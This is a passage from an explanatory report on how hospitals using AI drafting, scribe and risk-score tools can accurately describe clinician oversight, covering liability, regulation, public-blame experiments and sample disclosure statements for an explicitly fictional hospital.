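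Few clinicians have faced complaints about AI so far, though patients who don't know that AI was involved can't complain about it. HSJ (2026), a British health care publication, reported that the General Medical Council received eight such complaints in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

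British officials accept that responsibility needs to be clearer. A national commission on AI in health care received 761 responses to a call for evidence. Mondaq reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group said the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. techUK, an industry body, quotes the commission's finding that responsibility "should be shared across the system" without creating "excessive fear among clinicians".

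One of the commission's 44 recommendations is that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers should allocate responsibilities clearly (Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 on October 6, 2026, but this did not immediately change the law. Clearer contracts would help a hospital and a vendor settle who pays after an error, but a patient who hasn't seen the contract would still need someone to tell her where to complain.

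### The case for keeping clinicians answerable

Patients would be worse off if doctors could blame the software for everything. A patient can ask why her doctor rejected a warning or sent a particular message, and the doctor can explain, apologize and correct the record. She can't have that conversation with a language model, and a vendor's lawyers may know nothing about her case. When several organizations share responsibility, each can blame the others, which leaves the patient with nobody to question.

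Being responsible for an output also gives a clinician a reason to check it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study based on interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, most participants said physicians remained responsible for decisions. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." But three acknowledged that they had at times been at risk of being strongly influenced by an AI's output, so feeling responsible doesn't remove that risk. Cigna's doctors also signed denials in batches under their own names.

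Holding clinicians responsible works best when they are likely to catch the error. A doctor who was at the visit can correct a wrong dose in the AI scribe's note, and it is fair to blame her if she signs without reading. It works badly for algorithmic bias, which she can't see in one patient's file however much she has at stake. If she is held solely responsible for such errors, the vendor and the hospital also have less reason to prevent them.

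Clinicians should be responsible for reading the output and using reasonable judgment. Vendors and hospitals should be responsible for how often the tool is wrong, what they told clinicians about it and whether clinicians had time to check its output. This division is close to the General Medical Council's position, and it gives patients a named doctor to question without making that doctor responsible for how well the software works.

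### Limited roles now, less reliance on review later

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians the final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice." He makes one proposal for the present and another for the longer term.

For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited jobs. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguished between asking a clinician to explain a result kindly to a patient and asking her to check its accuracy. The two jobs need different skills and amounts of time. Hospitals would have to train clinicians for the job they were given and monitor how well the clinician and the AI performed together.

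A hospital could ask doctors reviewing draft replies to check only drug names, doses and any symptom that might be urgent. That would be more realistic than expecting them to verify everything. But the hospital would then have to find another way to catch errors in the rest of the message, or accept that some would reach patients.

In the longer term, Price wants AI that is safe without constant clinician oversight. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he urges the FDA and medical organizations to test how tools perform with minimal clinician involvement, including in places with little medical expertise. After a tool reached the market, experts would check random samples of its work.

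One of his examples shows why a tool has to be tested outside the clinic where it was built. An algorithm detected pneumonia well on X-rays at the hospital that developed it but failed at other hospitals, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings.

In a JAMA essay described by Advisory Board (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors think that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready to do some medical tasks without a clinician by 2030. Two of the four, a venture capitalist and the chief executive of Curai Health, may have a financial interest in that outcome. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians still want AI to have only a "supportive role".

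If tools do reach that standard, saying that the clinician is responsible will make even less sense. A doctor can't check a decision the system is designed to make without her, so the vendor and the organization using the tool would have to answer for it.

### Whom people blame for a missed diagnosis

Choi, Kim and colleagues ran two experiments on how people react when a hospital misses a diagnosis (*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, npj Digital Public Health, 2026). One experiment varied whether the error involved AI, a human doctor or both. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a doctor was, and were more likely to consider a complaint or legal action.

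The other experiment compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* defines as follows:

| Arrangement | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Has a limited oversight role while the AI does the main task |
| Sequential | Reviews or builds on an output that the AI has already produced |
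| Interactive | Makes an independent assessment and actively combines it with the AI's input |

The interactive arrangement led participants to hold the hospital significantly less responsible and to report that they were less likely to complain.

Draft replies and ambient scribes are sequential because the clinician starts from the AI's text. A hospital that tells patients "a clinician reviewed this" therefore can't assume they will be as forgiving as participants were of the interactive arrangement.

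The experiments measured blame in hypothetical cases where the hospital had already missed the diagnosis, so the results can't show whether any arrangement would have made a miss less likely. They also give hospitals a questionable incentive. The business school suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, and with about 17,000 malpractice suits a year in the United States, many would like to attract less blame. If participants' answers are a good guide, a hospital could reduce blame somewhat by describing its doctors as closely involved, even if the doctors had no more time to examine each case than before.

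## What an accurate statement about oversight contains

A hospital needs more than one sentence to describe its doctors' involvement accurately. The claim "a clinician reviews everything our AI produces" may well be true of draft replies. It is true of an ambient scribe only if doctors read the notes they sign. It is almost certainly false of a risk score, because the software scores every patient and staff usually look only at the ones it flags.

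### Five things to cover

A statement about oversight should tell the reader:

1. what the tool did;
2. who checked the result, and what they checked it against;
3. which errors that check can catch, and which it can't;
4. how the hospital monitors the tool;
5. how to question or correct the result.

"A clinician reviews everything" leaves all five unspecified. "AI helped with this message" could mean that software fixed the spelling or that it decided what to advise. "Reviewed" could mean that a doctor compared a discharge summary with the chart, which is likely to reveal a missing diagnosis, or that she just read the summary and thought it sounded right, which is not.

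Hospitals will probably be most tempted to leave out the limits of the check. The physicians in the MedStar simulation reviewed the drafts but missed two thirds of the faulty ones. A patient who hears only that a doctor read the reply may assume that a dangerous omission is very unlikely.

The statement should cover monitoring because reviewing one patient's file won't reveal algorithmic bias. The reader also needs a working way to respond. The patient in Jerusalem who phoned about her supposed aneurysm didn't have one.

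### Why patients and clinicians need different versions

A patient usually has one message or note and has to decide whether to act on it. She can check facts about her own life, such as which drugs she takes, but probably not whether a dose suits her kidneys. The patient's version of the statement should therefore point to what she can check and give her someone to call. AHRQ loosely describes a patient who reviews AI-assisted content as an additional "human in the loop".

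A clinician may use the same tool hundreds of times, so a paragraph about how it fails is worth her time. AHRQ suggests that she ask how accurate the tool is, whether anyone has studied its effect on patients' outcomes, and whether it works less well for some groups or in some situations. She also needs to know what to check first, because she can't tell from an error rate which line of a note may be wrong.

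A hospital's statements to patients and to clinicians about AI oversight have to agree. If the hospital would be embarrassed for patients to read the clinician version, the patient version probably promises too much.

The examples that follow are illustrations for an imaginary hospital. Dr. Osei and all the figures are fictional.

### A draft reply

For the patient:

> AI drafted this reply from your message and your record. Dr. Osei read the draft alongside your message and edited it, but she could have missed something, especially a symptom that needs urgent care. If you feel worse, or the advice doesn't fit what you told us, call the number below at any hour and a nurse will answer.

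For the clinician:

> These drafts more often leave out an urgent possibility than state something false. Read the patient's message first and decide whether any symptom needs care today, then check drug names and doses against the medication list. In our spring test, our doctors fixed 11 of 30 planted errors. The drafts failed to address an urgent symptom in 9 of 200 Spanish test messages and 4 of 200 English ones. This difference could be due to chance.

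The clinician version directs the doctor to read the patient's message first so that she is more likely to spot an omission, such as the child's possible diabetic emergency in the MedStar simulation.

The patient version is too short to describe monitoring. The hospital could describe it on a web page and link to that page from the message.

### An ambient-scribe note

For the patient:

> Software recorded your visit and drafted this note, and Dr. Osei checked the draft from memory. She may have missed a wrong detail or something the draft left out, so please check the medicines, allergies and symptoms in the note. If anything is wrong, tell us through the portal or by phone within 30 days, while we still have the recording.

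For the clinician:

> This scribe leaves things out more often than it makes things up. In March we compared 200 signed notes with their recordings. Twenty-two lacked something relevant, and nine contained something nobody had said, usually an examination finding. Before you open the draft, recall what mattered most in the visit, then check that the draft includes it. Also check drugs, doses and whose history the note describes. Omissions were more common in notes from visits with an interpreter (14 of 60, compared with 8 of 140 others), so replay the recording before you sign a note from an interpreted visit.

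The phrase "checked the draft against her memory" is less flattering than UCSF Health's promise of a careful check, but the version written for patients gives them a reason to read the note and a deadline for correcting it.

The phone number matters too. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2026), warn that patients with little experience of technology may find AI health tools hard to use and feel disempowered. If the only way to correct a note is a button in the portal, the hospital will hear least from those patients.

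An omission rate four times as high in interpreted visits also calls for more than a warning, because a busy doctor may not replay a recording even if the statement includes a clear instruction to do so. The hospital should probably stop using the scribe for those visits until the vendor fixes the problem.

### A risk score

For the patient:

> Software uses your record to estimate your risk of becoming seriously ill while you are here, and alerts a nurse when the risk looks high. The nurse checks every patient the software flags. The software misses some people, so your care team also examines you regularly, whatever your estimated risk. If you or your family think you are getting worse, press the call button and tell us.

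For the clinician:

> Last year the score flagged 280 of the 400 patients who deteriorated, and about one alert in six was right. It flagged 228 of the 300 deteriorating patients who already had a record here, but only 52 of the 100 who were new to us. We had too few Native American patients to give a separate result for them. The score works badly when vital signs are several hours old, so clinicians should check when they were last taken, then examine the patient. A low score is never a reason to dismiss a worried nurse or relative.

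The original claim fails completely in this case, because clinicians review only the alerts, and the patients most at risk from the tool's mistakes are the 120 who deteriorated without one. Patients would learn nothing about that danger from a statement on how carefully nurses read alerts, however it was worded.

In the last sentence of the clinician version, the hospital admits it doesn't know something, which is more useful to a doctor than a combined figure for several small groups.

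### Records a hospital would need

A hospital shouldn't copy these statements unless it has the records to support them.

| Claim | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Dr. Osei read the draft alongside your message | The share of sent drafts for which the clinician opened both the draft and the message, and for how long |
| Our doctors fixed 11 of 30 planted errors | Results of a planted-error test, separated by type of error |
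| Dr. Osei edited the reply | The draft and the sent version, plus the share of drafts that clinicians correct or discard |
| The scribe leaves things out more often than it makes things up | An audit that compares signed notes with recordings |
| The nurse checks every patient the score flags | The time from each alert to a bedside check, including alerts that nobody followed up |
| The score works less well for patients who are new to us | An audit by group that includes the patients the score missed |
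| Tell us if anything is wrong | How many patients asked for a correction, how many were right and how long they waited |

The share of drafts opened is only an upper limit on the share read. If clinicians opened 98% of the drafts they sent, a line saying the doctor had read the draft would be false for at least 200 in every 10,000 patients. The hospital could set the software to add the line only when the log supports it.

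A hospital can measure how often clinicians notice mistakes by planting errors, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If doctors fix 11 of 30 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 54%. If they fix 110 of 300, the range narrows to about 31% to 42%. Planting the errors in practice messages keeps patients safe. If the hospital plants them in real replies instead, the software has to stop any faulty reply that a doctor tries to send.

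Correction rates are hard to interpret on their own. If doctors start changing more drafts, the tool may have got worse or the doctors may have become more careful. An audit of the finished replies can help show which happened.

Even a basic record of what reviewers changed can show how often they overrule an AI. In six states, Medicare is testing AI in prior authorization, which means approving a treatment before paying for it. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) discusses records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's refusals.

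Those reviewers clearly weren't approving the AI's output in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with the company's matching program. The figures give a patient far more information than "a clinician reviews every denial", though they don't show whether the reviewers were right or would have refused any of the requests the AI approved. Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors, partly over late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, without telling the public.

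### What official guidance asks hospitals to say

AHRQ covers most of the five items but addresses them to different readers. It advises hospital leaders to ask vendors for validation data, known failure modes, hallucination rates and subgroup results. Once a tool is in use, AHRQ advises them to compare its performance with the vendor's figures and give staff a clear way to report AI-related safety problems. It also recommends that clinicians learn when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene.

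AHRQ is less demanding about informing patients. It says hospitals should "consider how and when" to inform them, particularly when AI writes documentation or influences decisions. It also says institutions should provide clear written disclosures, since individual clinicians can't be expected to explain every system. It suggests that patients ask whether AI summarized their visit or generated a recommendation, and how the clinician checked it.

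These are good questions, but AHRQ acknowledges that patients may not know AI was involved and that clinicians may not know how well the tool works. A hospital with the records in the table could give them the answers without waiting to be asked. AHRQ's advice to hospital leaders focuses on the tool's performance and omits the reviewer's, so a hospital could follow all of it without learning how many errors its doctors miss.

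In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. They call it an "initial, high-level document". A commentary, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), lists the guidance's core recommendations as a governance committee drawn from several disciplines, tests on local patients before a tool goes into use, and continuous monitoring for bias and declining performance.

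The guidance says hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care. The commentary calls this a "surprisingly hard line", which seems too strong, since each hospital can decide what is appropriate. Mondaq's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* applies "when appropriate" only to consent, so a manager who read only that summary would wrongly think notification is compulsory. The guidance leaves many details to hospitals, as the commentary notes, and a notice that said little more than "we use AI" could arguably satisfy it.

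In June 2026, CHAI followed with a set of governance "playbooks" and the Joint Commission with a voluntary certification for hospitals, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported. The certification standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

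The program does not certify individual AI products. Patients may not realize this if they see "certified for responsible use of AI" on a hospital's website. The certificate could be good evidence that a committee examined the scribe and that someone monitors it, but a patient can't learn from it whether her doctor read the note.

### What record vendors must show users

Hospitals rely on vendors for much of the information that a statement for clinicians should contain, and US rules are about to require less of those vendors. Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These "source attributes" include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data used to train it, and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*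 (2024), vendors had to provide them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Such a summary is often called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the requirement applied to tools a vendor supplied as part of its certified product. That would leave out a stand-alone tool that a hospital bought elsewhere. In *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the requirement to cover generative AI used to support decisions. It was less clear whether it covered an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

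In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes both the source attribute requirement and vendors' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements remain in force until December 28, 2026.

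Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools. That objection seems right, because a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert has time to read about its training data, even though a nurse responding to the alert does not.

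The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to taking over the vetting of AI. ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

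Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal rule left for tools outside the FDA's device review. This slightly overstates the change, because the FDA's conditions for exempting decision-support software still apply. ONC said in 2024 that the information vendors provided could help clinicians comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Hospitals and clinicians must still comply with it, but they are losing their right to that information.

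Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and again with each model update. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements and reports concerns that vendors could sell removed features as optional extras. A large hospital group can probably insist on the information, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms and is also less likely to run its own bias tests.

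Even the full set of source attributes described the tool, not the people checking it. Hospitals have always had to find out for themselves how many errors their clinicians catch.

### Length, alarm and lawsuits

ONC's experience with model cards supports the objection that such statements are too long. Clinicians who won't open a 31-item card may not read a page of audit results either. But the clinician versions above have only four to six sentences, and the full records can go to the committee that oversees the tool. Patients will also stop reading three sentences that appear under every message, so a hospital could show the full statement the first time and a shorter one later, as long as the shorter one still includes whom to call.

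It's harder to judge whether mentioning possible errors would alarm patients. In the Duke experiment, the AI label lowered satisfaction only slightly, but it didn't mention errors. "She could have missed something" might worry people more. That warning might also be useful, since Dullabh and colleagues cite emerging evidence that patients mistake an AI's confident tone for accuracy.

A hospital can use a rough calculation to decide whether the benefit of the statement justifies the worry. In the earlier worked example, about 133 hazardous replies in 10,000 got past clinicians who noticed a third of errors. If the statement led one in ten of the patients who received those replies to call, and 1% of everyone else, the hospital would catch about 13 hazardous replies and receive about 100 unnecessary calls, or seven or eight for each one caught. Most clinics would presumably accept that. They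 might not if only one in 100 of the patients who received hazardous replies noticed the danger, because there would then be about 75 unnecessary calls for each one caught. A hospital could try the statement with some patients first and count the calls.

The legal objection has some force, because a patient's lawyer could use "our doctors fixed 11 of 30 planted errors" to argue that the hospital knew its review was weak and carried on. A hospital that fears this may decide not to run the test, which would leave its patients worse off than if it ran the test and kept the results private.

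Vague reassurance carries legal risks too. Texas used an ordinary consumer protection law against Pieces over its advertised error rates, and a similar law might apply to a hospital that promised patients more than its records support. After a harmful mistake, a written promise that the doctor "carefully checks" every note would be awkward to defend if the log showed that she signed the note in five seconds. A hospital whose lawyers won't let it publish a detection rate can still tell patients what the doctor checked the note against, and it can stop promising that the check makes the note accurate.
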